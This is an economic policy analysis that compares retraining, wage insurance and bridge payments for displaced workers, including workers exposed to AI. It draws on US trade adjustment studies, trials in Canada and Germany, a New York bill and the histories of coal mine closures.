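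Hyman's study is better evidence on whether TAA helped, because who received it depended more on chance. It is less conclusive about training, because approval also brought longer income support, which gave people time to look for a better job. Hyman does find signs that training accounted for the lasting part of the gain.

If gains from training fade, retraining younger workers looks much less attractive. Suppose the $4,000 raise in the earlier example shrank in equal steps to nothing over ten years. It would then be worth about $18,200 to both the 30-year-old and the 55-year-old, and neither would recover the cost of the course if she had a job waiting.

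### Programs designed with employers

The most impressive results from randomized trials come from programs that train people for a particular industry, such as information technology or health care. They screen applicants, teach technical and workplace skills, and use close ties with employers to place graduates. The economist Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed several such trials and found that earnings rose by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. They attribute the gains to better-paid jobs and not just to more people finding work.

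Those figures should not be applied directly to displaced mid-career workers. The programs mostly served people with low wages, many of them young, and accepted only applicants who seemed likely to succeed. A $26,000 job is a 30 percent raise for someone who earned $20,000, but a pay cut of about two-thirds for a laid-off engineer who earned $80,000. Employers may also be less willing to hire a 55-year-old beginner than a 25-year-old one, and the trials provide little evidence on that.

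Employer involvement also seems to help in the national system, though the evidence is weaker. Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the current federal training law. They scored each person's change in pay and in how routine the work was. Apprentices had the highest rate of success, and they still did well when compared with similar participants. But employers choose their apprentices and may pick people who would have done well anyway. Apprenticeships made up 2 percent of training under the law in 2023–24, so a large expansion would need many more employers willing to hire beginners.

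### Can workers in AI-exposed jobs retrain?

The best evidence on this question so far comes from the same federal records. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had left occupations with many tasks that AI could do, such as customer service, cashier and clerical jobs. It compared those who received training to those who received only job-search help, matching them on former occupation, age, education, location and other characteristics. The final sample contained about 108,000 periods of training between 2012 and 2023.

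In the nine months after leaving the program, trainees from jobs more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the comparison group, a gain of around 14 percent. Their gain was about 25 percent smaller than that of trainees from less exposed jobs. Trainees who aimed for occupations with a lot of AI-related work gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than the average for trainees from the more exposed jobs. Training for work that AI affects less seems to have been the better choice, at least in the short run.

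Hyman, Lahey and colleagues' *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a revised version with data through 2024, finds that gains for people from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. It attributes the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations.

These effects are very large. Even the earlier estimate comes to nearly $6,000 a year, about four times the average gain in the Washington study. But there are good reasons for caution. Caseworkers help decide who gets training, and they may favor people with more drive or a clearer plan, which the records do not show. The main results include only people who had earnings in every quarter measured, although adding the others changed little. The data also omit earnings during the course, so the $1,470 does not subtract the wages trainees gave up. Nine months is too short to tell whether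 the gains fade, as they did under TAA.

Jacobs and Canedy are more skeptical of the system as a whole. Fewer than 5 percent of the participants in their data received any formal training. Among people whose jobs could be traced, 45 percent returned to their previous industry and 27 percent to their previous occupation. About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterward, but only 39 percent moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29 percent to jobs with less routine manual work. Before they enrolled, trainees had earned roughly half as much as other participants. Many were probably at a low point in their earnings, and their pay would have partly recovered without a course.

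The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a training system can help a small number of people while doing little for most of those who use it. However, neither paper studies workers known to have lost their jobs to AI. Hyman and his co-authors classify people by what AI could do in their former occupation, regardless of why they left it. Jacobs and Canedy measure how routine a job is, which reflects older kinds of automation. They acknowledge that someone who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI.

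The trainees also differ from the professionals whom AI might displace. Their median age was 30, and 62.5 percent had low incomes. After training, 16 percent of those whose new occupation was recorded drove heavy trucks, and many others worked as nurses or medical assistants. These jobs can be a good move for a former cashier, but they would usually mean a large pay cut for a 50-year-old accountant, even if the training succeeded.

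Many office workers may be able to change jobs without much public help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 34.7 million Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, and rates 23.9 million of them as better able than the typical worker to cope with losing a job. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. The estimate could help officials decide where to offer training first, but the paper does not test whether training would work for those people.

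The state of the job market may matter more than who the trainees are. The gains that Hyman and his co-authors found came mostly from recent years, when employers were unusually short of staff. They suggest that a certificate helps most when companies are willing to consider people they would normally turn down. But the economist David Card and colleagues reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found evidence of larger benefits when unemployment is high. If Hyman and his co-authors are right, a course that added $3,000 a quarter in 2023 might add much less if AI displaced many people at once and other employers were cutting back too.

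## Wage insurance

Retraining tries to raise the pay a displaced worker can command. Wage insurance takes her lower pay as given and makes up part of the difference for a limited time. While she works in the new job, she receives:

payment = share × (old wage − new wage)

Wage insurance payments end after a fixed period or when they reach a cap, whichever comes first. A worker whose new job pays as much as her old one gets nothing. Unemployment benefits stop when a worker starts a new job, which is when wage insurance begins, so wage insurance covers some of the lost pay that unemployment benefits don't. It also rewards workers for going back to work.

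Wage insurance is so named because it is designed as social insurance, not an income transfer, according to the Upjohn Institute's *President Obama Proposes Wage Insurance Program*. It has no real private market. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) suggests that one reason is that the people keenest to buy a policy would be those who already expected to lose their jobs.

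### The American version

Economists had proposed wage insurance by 1984, and Congress added a small pilot to TAA in 2002. A permanent version followed in 2009. It paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years if the Labor Department had attributed their layoffs to trade. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600. For most of that time, each worker's total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Both limits were slightly higher in the first two years.

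Suppose a 55-year-old loses a job that paid $48,000 and finds one that pays $34,000, well below the wage ceiling. The program pays her half the $14,000 gap, or $7,000 a year, until she reaches the $10,000 cap after about 17 months. Over two years she loses $28,000 in pay and gets back 36 percent of it. Half the gap for two years equals one full year's gap, so the cap affects only people whose pay has fallen by more than $10,000 a year. About 85 percent of recipients never reached it.

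The wage ceiling was harsher. An accountant who went from $90,000 to $55,000 would lose $35,000 a year and receive nothing.

The two years began when the worker found a job or when her regular unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. Those benefits usually lasted 26 weeks, so someone who needed a year to find work had about 18 months of payments left. State agencies calculated the old wage from hourly pay and hours in the last full week of work. They left out overtime, bonuses and severance pay, so workers had little chance to inflate the gap between their old and new wages.

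Economists expect such payments to shorten unemployment in two ways. While the payments last, a $34,000 offer is worth $41,000 a year to the worker in the example, so she is more likely to take it. She also has more reason to look for work, because she gains more from any low offer. Returning to work sooner may protect her pay too, since people who have been out of work for a long time tend to get worse offers.

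### Comparing workers on either side of 50

To find out whether the program worked this way, Hyman and colleagues used its age limit. A worker laid off just after turning 50 should differ little from one laid off just before, except that the older one can get wage insurance at once. The economists linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau employment records for about 76,500 workers from roughly 1,000 firms. They fitted a trend in outcomes by age on each side of 50 and measured the jump at 50. People who turned 50 soon after a layoff could still qualify, so the economists left out workers who were up to 18 months younger than 50 when laid off and extended the younger group's trend to 50.

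Federal disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. A simple comparison would mix that effect with the effect of wage insurance. To separate the two, the economists looked at 48,500 workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same change in disability rules at 50 but could not get wage insurance at any age, so any jump among them should reflect the disability rules alone. The economists subtracted that jump from the one among the 28,000 workers with approved petitions.

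| Jump at age 50, two years after the layoff | Approved for TAA | Denied TAA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four years. Workers just under the age limit spent nearly 18 months in their first spell without a job, and eligible workers spent about three months less. The margin of error for that reduction is wide, from roughly three weeks to five months.

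Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, a gain of 27 percent, not counting the wage insurance payments. About two-thirds of the gain came from more time in work. The rest came from higher earnings while employed, mostly in the fourth year. A June 2024 revision of the paper reports the same main results.

### How large was the effect?

Much of the estimated gain comes from the correction for disability insurance. A chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the paper, shows a four-year drop in earnings of about $14,000 among denied workers. Without the correction, the gain would therefore be closer to $4,000 than to $18,000.

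The economists tested the correction at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but eligibility for wage insurance does not change. Employment and earnings among approved workers fell at 55 by about as much as they had among denied workers at 50. This is good evidence that the disability rules have a large effect and that approved workers respond to them too. But the correction also assumes that the two groups would have responded equally at 50. Approved workers may have needed disability insurance less because they could draw TAA's long unemployment benefits while they trained, in which case the correction is too large. The economists point to a bias in the other direction, because approved workers tended to come from firms in deeper trouble and may have had worse prospects.

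The effect is also large compared with the number of people who received payments. By the paper's figures, about half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them got wage insurance, or at most about one eligible worker in eight. The main analysis concentrates on firms where take-up was probably higher, and the offer could also have helped people who never received a payment, for example by leading them to search harder and find a job that paid too much to qualify. Still, it is hard to see how these factors could account for an increase of 17 points. The paper's model of job search predicts that wage insurance would shorten time out of work by about half a calendar quarter, roughly half the measured reduction.

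Another complication is that workers under 50 still had the rest of TAA. Some were out of work because they were taking courses, which might have raised their pay later. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, compared 1,003 TAA participants aged 50 to 54 with 1,027 aged 45 to 49. The older group went back to work sooner, but after about three years it earned the same as the younger group or slightly less. According to the 2024 paper, comparing such broad age groups understates the benefit, because people laid off later in life tend to earn less afterward anyway.

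Wage insurance probably got older workers back to work sooner, since employment rose at age 50 among approved workers even without the correction. The size of the gain is much less certain.

### Does it pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues calculate that the program saved the government more than it cost. They estimate that it cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration. They estimate the savings at $10,818, with slightly more than half coming from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from tax on higher earnings.

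A general wage insurance program would save less on unemployment benefits than TAA's did. TAA participants could draw benefits for up to three years while they trained, so the government saved a month of benefits for each month sooner they returned to work. A worker who gets only regular benefits and returns after 15 months instead of 18 saves the government nothing in benefits, because hers ended long before.

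At the paper's income and payroll tax rates, which total about 27 percent, a gain of $18,260 would bring in about $4,900 in taxes, still more than the program's cost. A gain of $4,000 would bring in about $1,100, which is less than the cost. But the estimated cost may also be too high, because it assumes that just over half of eligible workers receive the average payment. If only one in eight did, the cost would be about $850 per eligible worker, and even the smaller gain would cover it. So the program may well have paid for itself even if the estimated gain is much too large. A better-known program would cost more per eligible worker, so it would need a larger gain to pay for itself.

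### Smaller effects in Canada and Germany

The Canadian government tested wage insurance in five cities in 1995 and 1996. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010) describes the results. The test included 8,144 displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years. Half, chosen by lottery, were offered 75 percent of the gap between their old and new wages, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week. To qualify for payments, they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the payments ended two years after the offer.

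The offer raised the share who found full-time work within those 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points but had almost no effect on how long people drew unemployment benefits. Fifteen months after the lottery, the group with the offer was earning 4.6 percent less than the control group, perhaps because some people had taken worse jobs than they otherwise would have. Over those 15 months, the program cost the government a net $1,340 (Canadian) per person offered it.

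Only two in ten of those offered the supplement received any money, and six in ten did not find a job in time. People in focus groups said the offer didn't make them search harder or start earlier, but it did lead them to consider entry-level jobs in their own field or others.

Germany ran a scheme for workers aged 50 and over from 2003 to 2011. It paid half of the gap in take-home pay during the first year and 30 percent during the second. Few people used it, with fewer than 10,000 participants up to 2006 and almost 20,000 by 2011. In *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016) mailed a brochure about the scheme to randomly chosen unemployed men, which raised awareness of it by 20 percentage points. More men aged 50 to 54 took up the scheme as a result, but no more of them found jobs, so the extra payments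 seem to have been a windfall. Men aged 55 to 59 became about 4 percentage points more likely to find a new job in the medium run. Men over 60 were unaffected.

The brochure trial measured the effect of making more people aware of wage insurance, not the effect of offering it. An earlier study compared eligible workers with others when the scheme began and found no significant effect on their chances of finding work, but with so few participants, it could easily have missed an effect.

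| | United States, from 2009 | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wage gap paid | 50% | 75% | 50%, then 30% |
| Eligible workers | Aged 50 and over, displaced by trade | At least three years in the old job | Aged 50 and over |
| Time limit for finding work | No fixed deadline, but a late start shortened the payments | 26 weeks | At least 120 days of unemployment benefits left |
| Approval before starting the job | Not required | Offer made in advance | Worker had to apply first |
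| Effect on return to work | 8 to 17 points over two years | 4.4 points within 26 weeks | No clear overall effect |

Hyman and colleagues attribute the weaker foreign results partly to these rules. The American pilot before 2009 also had a 26-week deadline and reached few people. Under the later rules, more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, according to Hyman and colleagues, so a similar deadline would have excluded them.

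The deadline is a good explanation for low take-up but a weaker one for the small effect on how quickly people found work. People who must find a job within six months have more reason to hurry, and Voyer recommends a time limit when speed is the goal. The effect may instead have been small because the Canadians, without TAA's long benefits during training, had less time out of work to shorten. Hyman and colleagues tested this in their model and found that cutting benefits to 26 weeks would shrink the effect of wage insurance by no more than 7 percent.

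The Canadian lottery is the most reliable evidence on whether an offer of wage insurance speeds up re-employment, though its rules were stricter than the American ones. If the true American effect were between the two estimates, wage insurance would still compare well with many training courses. But a government that adopts it mainly to save on unemployment benefits may save less than it expects.

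Wage insurance was never meant only to get people back to work faster. Recipients in Canada got an average of 8,705 Canadian dollars over 64 weeks of work. Voyer concludes that the supplement could succeed as compensation for workers who bear an unfair share of the cost of economic change. As compensation, a payment serves its purpose even if the worker would have taken the same job without it.

### Does it push people into worse jobs?

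Wage insurance pays more to people who accept lower wages, so it could lead them to take jobs beneath their skills. Hyman and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Compared with workers under the age limit, eligible workers joined firms of similar age and size, in industries that paid about as well, and did not change employers more often. Their pay in the first full quarter of work was slightly higher, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 11 percent. Given this imprecision and the lower earnings in Canada, wage insurance could still modestly reduce job quality.

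Supporters had also hoped that the payments would help people move out of declining industries while they learned a new trade on the job. Most displaced workers in the American study did change industries, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so than ineligible ones, and no more likely to work in a different county. Workers in their thirties might respond differently, since they have more years to benefit from a career change, but the study measures the effect only around age 50.

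### Who keeps the money?

Employers could take some of the money by lowering the wages they offer. Suppose a company would normally pay $36,000 a year for a job, and the applicant used to earn $48,000. If wage insurance covers half the gap, she would receive $42,000 in total. If the company offers $34,000 instead, she would receive $41,000. She loses $1,000, while the company saves $2,000.

American employers had little opportunity to lower wages in response to wage insurance. They generally did not know which workers received it, and the states paid it directly into workers' bank accounts. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible. In a national program covering most displaced workers, a company could assume that many applicants would receive the payments and offer lower wages. Germany limited this problem by requiring subsidized jobs to pay the wage in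 the collective agreement or, where there was none, at least the customary local wage.

A national program would also make it more likely that recipients took jobs from other applicants, the problem Bloom raised about the Texas programs.

### Losses it does not cover

Most wage insurance ends long before the worker's loss does. Under TAA's rules, the worker in the first section's example, who took a $40,000 job after nine months, would have received $8,750 over 21 months, less than 8 percent of her discounted loss of $114,700. In Canada, 44 percent of recipients were still drawing the supplement when it expired. Voyer suggests reducing the payments gradually to avoid a sudden drop in income, but this would cover little more of the loss.

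Wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no job. In the American study, about a fifth of workers just under the age limit had not found work within four years, and wage insurance did not measurably change that share. It also cannot help a graduate who has not yet been hired, because she has no previous wage to insure.

Wage insurance is therefore best suited to a labor market in which most displaced workers can find jobs, but worse ones. *Resilient by Design*, a 2025 proposal for supporting workers displaced by AI, would offer them wage insurance, retraining and longer unemployment benefits, but would put more emphasis on an income guarantee if AI caused large and lasting joblessness.

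### What a national program would cost

The economist Robert Litan has proposed wage insurance, alone or with others, since the 1980s. He now offers a costed strategy to protect workers from disruption by AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Wage insurance, at least, would be cheap nationally if its terms resembled TAA's.

About 1.1 million long-tenured workers are displaced each year. The survey in the first section suggests that two-thirds of them find new jobs, and that half of those jobs pay less than the old ones. At those rates, roughly 370,000 people a year would qualify for a program open to workers displaced for any reason. At TAA's average payment of $5,600, the program would cost about $2.1 billion a year. If every recipient reached the $10,000 cap, it would cost $3.7 billion. Giving all 1.1 million workers TAA's training and income support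 would cost about $40 billion.

Even if AI tripled the number of displaced workers and every recipient reached the cap, wage insurance would cost about $11 billion. This estimate assumes that the same share of displaced workers would find new jobs, which might not be true if many employers were cutting jobs at once.

The program is cheap mainly because it pays each recipient little. If it covered half of a $10,000 annual wage gap for ten years instead of two, each recipient would get $50,000. At the current rate of displacement, the yearly cost would eventually reach about $18.5 billion, before counting any savings.

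### New York's bill

The New York State Assembly's *Transitional Wage Insurance Program* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would create wage insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI or other automation. It would pay the entire gap between a worker's old and new weekly wages for up to 104 weeks, with a total limit of $10,000. It has no age limit and no ceiling on the new wage, so it could help the accountant whom TAA would have turned away.

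The bill covers twice as much of the gap as TAA did, but most people with large losses would get the same $10,000, only sooner. The table shows what a worker whose old job paid $48,000 would receive if she found a new one right away.

| New pay | Total under TAA | Payments last | Total under New York's bill | Payments last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $44,000 | $4,000 | 24 months | $8,000 | 24 months |
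| $38,000 | $10,000 | 24 months | $10,000 | 12 months |
| $34,000 | $10,000 | 17 months | $10,000 | 9 months |
| $24,000 | $10,000 | 10 months | $10,000 | 5 months |

Paying the whole gap weakens a worker's incentive to look for better pay. Under TAA, a worker who got a $1,000 raise kept $500 of it, before tax, because her payments fell by the other $500. Under the New York bill, she would keep none of it until the payments ended. Someone choosing between jobs at $44,000 and $47,000 would have the same income in either for two years, so an employer could offer the lower wage without making the job less attractive during that time. The cap limits this problem for larger pay cuts because the payments run out within months.

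The bill also compares weekly wages without adjusting for hours. If a worker moved from 40 hours a week to 20 at the same hourly rate, the bill would count half of her old pay as a wage loss and cover all of that loss until she reached the cap. TAA and the Canadian trial generally required full-time work, and Germany adjusted its payments for hours. New York's labor commissioner could add such a rule, since the bill allows further eligibility criteria.

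The old wage would be the worker's average weekly pay in the best-paid quarter of the period used to calculate unemployment benefits. A few months of heavy overtime could increase the gap between the old and new wages. The bill also defines a new job as one accepted after receiving unemployment benefits. Someone who found lower-paid work before her layoff took effect would apparently get nothing, even though she did what wage insurance is meant to encourage.

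To qualify, a worker must have lost her job "in whole or in substantial part" because of automation or AI. The commissioner could rely on employer records, the worker's testimony and labor market data, and could not reject a claim only because the employer refused to provide documents. That protects workers from uncooperative employers, but it does not make the cause of a layoff easier to establish. The bill includes no dedicated source of funding, so the legislature would have to provide the money.

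Deciding eligibility after a worker starts a new job could undermine the incentive to return to work. TAA certified whole groups of workers, so many could know they would qualify before accepting a job. In New York, each worker would apply within 60 days of starting the new job, and the state would then decide whether she had lost her old one because of AI. She would have to choose between a $34,000 offer and a longer search without knowing whether she would get the $10,000.

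## Early retirement and longer income support

Workers who never find another job get nothing from wage insurance, but they can still receive severance, unemployment insurance or bridge payments. Severance is money an employer pays when it ends a job. Bridge payments give older displaced workers an income from when they lose their jobs until their ordinary pensions begin.

Severance, unemployment insurance and bridge payments each restore a different part of the loss. A worker keeps her severance even if she starts a new job the next day, but the amount usually depends on her years of service, so it may be far too small if she stays out of work for a long time. American federal law does not require employers to pay any. Unemployment insurance replaces part of her wage for a limited time and adds nothing to her pension. An American can usually stay on her old employer's health plan for only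 18 months, paying the whole premium herself. A bridge payment can protect income, pension and health cover together. Germany's current scheme for coal workers also subsidizes their health insurance and tops up their pensions, at a cost of up to €5 billion between 2020 and 2048, according to a Bundestag document.

None of the three restores a worker's career or the raises and skills it would have brought. Coal mining is a good industry for comparing them because several countries shut down their mines on very different terms.

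### British miners

More than 200,000 British miners, about 90 percent of the industry's workforce, lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994. Pit closures sped up after a year-long strike ended in 1985. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) follows 2,152 miners who left the pits for good between 1979 and 1995, at ages 25 to 55. Because hardly any miners kept their jobs, the paper compares them with factory workers of similar age, pay and location.

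In the first year, the miners earned 80 to 90 percent less than the factory workers. Those who found work took a pay cut of about 40 percent and were still 20 percent behind after fifteen years. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the total loss over fifteen years was four to six years of their previous pay, compared with 1.7 years for the American men whom Davis and von Wachter followed for two decades. The six-year figure counts every miner who disappeared from the payroll records as earning nothing, although some had become self-employed. The four-year figure excludes miners who did not return to a payroll within four years.

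Neither figure subtracts what the miners received for leaving, which was a lot for older men. A minister told Parliament in 1984 that their benefits were the best for any major industrial group in the country (Hansard, 1984). A man of 54 could get lump sums of more than £24,000. If he remained unemployed, he could also get about £80 a week, rising with the cost of living, until he turned 65.

The average miner in the study had earned £355 a week in 2000 prices, or roughly £190 in 1984 prices. At that wage, the 54-year-old would have earned about £109,000 in the eleven years before he turned 65. Under the redundancy terms, he would have received about £70,000, nearly two-thirds as much, without working.

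Those terms also gave him little reason to look for another job. If he found one at 40 percent below his old wage, he would earn about £114 a week but lose the £80 benefit, leaving him only £34 better off for working full time. The benefit went only to men who were unemployed or sick, and the government kept that condition when it revised the scheme (Hansard 1985). Rud and colleagues cite a study that found that about half of former miners in 1991 described themselves as permanently sick or retired early. Poor health and a lack of jobs must explain much of this, but the benefit rules probably contributed.

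Younger men got much less. According to Hansard (1983), miners who left before 50 received only a lump sum based on their age, service and pay. This was an improvement on the terms described in Hansard (1980), under which men under 35 got nothing and others under 55 could receive at most £1,250.

The system therefore encouraged older men to leave first and younger ones to transfer to another pit. In a March 1984 letter, the energy secretary, Walker (1984), wrote that some 20,000 men had left on redundancy terms in the past year without a single compulsory redundancy. This approach worked only while there were other pits to transfer to. For a man who left at 55, Hansard (1983) gives an average public cost of £12,000 in the first year and about £3,500 in each later year. The total by age 65 was roughly £43,500, excluding unemployment benefit in the first year.

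The British government spent heavily on the coal miners closest to retirement, though Britain is often said to have done nothing for its miners. The pit closures were still a shock, one that Godinho, in *Ensuring a Just Transition*, calls "unmanaged." The money could not provide jobs for the next generation. IDDRI and Climate Strategies' *Coal Transition in the United Kingdom* reports that many people in the former coalfields were still out of work and on incapacity benefits after most of the miners had reached retirement age.

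### American coal workers

Coal employment in the United States fell by more than half in the decade after 2011, mainly because new drilling methods had made natural gas cheap. No national settlement covered the workers. Congress eventually rescued the health benefits and pensions of retired union miners whose companies had gone bankrupt, but most workers who lost their jobs in mid-career had to rely on ordinary programs.

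Colmer, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal*, used tax and census records to follow 29,500 people who had worked full time in coal from 2007 to 2011. Between 2012 and 2019, these workers lost 1.6 years' worth of their old pay compared with similar workers who had less experience in coal or none. At the 2011 average of about $92,000 a year, that comes to nearly $150,000 each. The average loss includes people who kept their coal jobs throughout, so displaced workers probably lost more.

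The coal workers worked about four months less over the eight years and earned 17 percent less in the years when they did work. They also spent about four months more receiving Social Security benefits, apparently mostly disability insurance, judging by tax forms. Disability insurance seems to have served some of them as an unofficial bridge payment, but the extra Social Security income amounted to only 0.08 years of their old pay, or 5 percent of what they had lost. Disability insurance is also a bad substitute for a bridge payment because applicants have to show that they cannot do substantial work, which discourages them from looking for it.

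*Trapped or Transferred* (Hyun, 2025) studied a much larger group, 1.35 million workers who left coal, oil and gas extraction between 1999 and 2019. For each 1 percent fall in national fossil-fuel employment, exposed workers became 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 0.16 percent less a year on average. These figures measure how sensitive workers were to a downturn, so they cannot be compared directly with the total losses in the other two studies.

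The timing of the losses matters more for income support. Earnings fell only slightly at first, perhaps because of severance pay or short-lived new jobs. The losses then grew for seven years, and after ten years workers had recovered only part of them. A worker with six months of unemployment benefits would have used them up years before the losses peaked.

The two American studies disagree about whether changing industries helps. Hyun found that workers who stayed in fossil fuels lost nearly twice as much as those who switched. Colmer and colleagues found that coal workers earned about 30 percent less in years when they worked outside mining, but 12 to 16 percent less when they stayed. This may be partly because Hyun's data include oil and gas extraction, where more jobs use skills that employers in other industries want. Neither study found that moving to another area eliminated the losses,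 though the people who moved differed from those who stayed.

### Negotiated closures in Germany and Spain

Germany closed its hard-coal mines far more slowly. The Ruhr region had about 479,000 coal miners in 1955, 143,000 in 1980 and 3,400 when the last mine shut in 2018. Many who left in the early decades found work in nearby metal plants.

In 2007, when the Ruhr still had about 24,000 miners, the federal government announced that coal subsidies would end in 2018. WRI's *The Ruhr Region's Pivot from Coal Mining* describes the agreement that coal companies, unions and governments then reached. Miners gave up wage increases and shared shifts to avoid layoffs. About 10,600 moved to other coal jobs, and the companies promised to retrain others for different energy work.

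Older coal miners in Germany could retire early. The 2007 law that paid for the mine closures, the *Gesetz zur Finanzierung der Beendigung des subventionierten Steinkohlenbergbaus zum Jahr 2018*, allowed bridge payments for up to five years to underground miners from age 50 and surface workers from 57. The federal government could pay up to two-thirds of the cost.

The eleven years' notice was as valuable as the payments. An underground miner who was 39 when the government announced the closures would be 50 when the last mine closed. If the mines had shut at once, he would have been far too young for a bridge payment. Because of the delay, he could earn wages for another eleven years and then receive an income until his pension.

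This was a very expensive way to help miners. Godinho cites a German parliament estimate that the phase-out cost €38 billion from 2006 to 2018. Germany had about 32,000 miners in 2007, so this comes to about €1.2 million per miner, enough to pay each of them a full wage for decades. The miners received only part of the money. The 2007 law alone set aside up to €13.9 billion to close mines and subsidize the sale of coal that cost more to mine than to import. The €38 billion estimate may also include obligations that Germany would have had anyway.

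Spain reached a quicker settlement in October 2018, shortly before European Union rules on state aid forced most of its remaining pits to close. Miners aged 48 or over could retire early, and younger ones would get €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year of service. For a miner with ten years' service, the second part came to nearly a year's wages. The deal covered little more than 1,000 jobs, so its generous terms cost far less than they would have in the Ruhr.

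| | Regular payments for older workers | Help for younger workers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, mid-1980s | From age 50, to 65 at the latest, only while out of work | Lump sum; transfers while other pits stayed open |
| United States, after 2011 | No national scheme | Unemployment insurance |
| Germany, hard coal, from 2007 | From 50 underground or 57 on the surface, for up to five years | Transfers and retraining |
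| Spain, 2018 | Early retirement from 48 | €10,000 plus 35 days' pay per year of service |

No study has compared German or Spanish miners who received bridge payments with similar miners who did not, so Britain's large losses do not prove that a negotiated settlement would have prevented them. Germany also had a stronger industrial economy around its mines and spread the job losses over many more years. NewClimate Institute (2022) concludes from past coal closures that support for workers limited the rise in poverty and unemployment but mostly failed to get people into secure new jobs. Preventing poverty may be enough for a 58-year-old, but it is less likely to be enough for a 40-year-old who is 25 years from retirement.

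### Why bridge payments suit older workers

A bridge payment until retirement is not a sensible offer to a 30-year-old. Suppose it replaces 60 percent of a $50,000 wage until age 65. Discounted at 5 percent, it costs about $130,000 for a 60-year-old worker and $491,000 for a 30-year-old. If the 30-year-old could have found a job at $40,000, she would also lose $655,000 in discounted wages by not working.

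The 60-year-old has worse alternatives. She has few working years left to recover the cost of retraining, and displaced workers her age are much less likely than younger ones to return to work.

But the workers who are easiest to retire early do not always lose the most. Colmer and colleagues found that older coal workers had smaller total earnings losses than younger ones, even though they were more likely to stop working. Haywood, Janser and Koch (2024) estimate in *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* that unemployment accounts for only a small part of what German coal workers lose. Lower wages and less secure jobs matter more, so the losses are largest for middle-aged workers, who have reached a high wage and would have earned it for many more years.

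Germany's current scheme for coal workers does not start until age 58. MCC's *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (2024), a summary of the same study by a Berlin climate institute, says that bridge payments in lignite (brown coal) mining will cost €1.6 billion. That averages about €160,000 per worker across the industry's roughly 10,000 workers, including those too young to receive anything. Paying workers who moved to lower-paid jobs the full difference in wages for five years would cost €0.6 billion.

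MCC says this kind of wage insurance would reduce the workers' total loss almost to zero, which seems optimistic. The study puts the loss at €1.5 billion if the mines close in 2038 and €2.2 billion if they close in 2030, so €0.6 billion in payments would have to reduce the loss by more than twice that amount. The estimate comes from a model of job search, and the Canadian and German trials of wage insurance had weaker effects than supporters had hoped. The comparison is still a good argument for offering some support to people in their forties.

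*Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou 2026) finds that affected workers' annual earnings fell by 8.6 percent between 2015 and 2019, when Germany had begun planning to close coal power plants but direct support for workers had not yet begun. Middle-aged and less educated workers bore most of the loss. Nearly all of it fell on people in electricity generation, with little effect on miners.

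Public bridge payments can also replace money that companies would have paid anyway. More than half of lignite workers in Germany's two largest mining areas were already retiring before 58, at their employers' expense. MCC's *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019) estimated that the state scheme would save the companies €1.7 billion without shrinking the workforce any faster. Requiring employers to keep paying what they had already promised would have left more public money for workers with no such arrangement.

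### Dockworkers and soldiers

Employers on the US Pacific coast paid for a settlement of this kind themselves. In 1960 the longshore union agreed to let shipping companies bring in machines and drop work rules that required more men than a job needed. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund, for a total of $29 million by 1966. A longshoreman who retired at 65 after 25 years' service got $7,920, or he could retire up to three years earlier and take the money as a monthly income. The employers also promised the union's fully registered members a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their hours.

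The fund never had to pay the guaranteed income, because growing trade kept the docks busy. That makes the agreement a better test of early retirement than of income insurance. It suited an aging workforce but gave much less to casual workers and men without full registration. The union had bargaining power because it could block the machines. Most workers exposed to AI have no such power over their employers. But a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September 2026 would make large AI companies pay into a trust fund for workers, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World* (2026).

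The Pentagon used severance and early pensions to shrink the armed forces after the Cold War. Military pensions normally required 20 years of service, so someone who had to leave after 16 would have lost a pension they had nearly earned. Congress temporarily allowed the services to grant pensions after 15 years. People with at least six years of service could volunteer to leave with either a lump sum or yearly payments for twice as many years as they had served.

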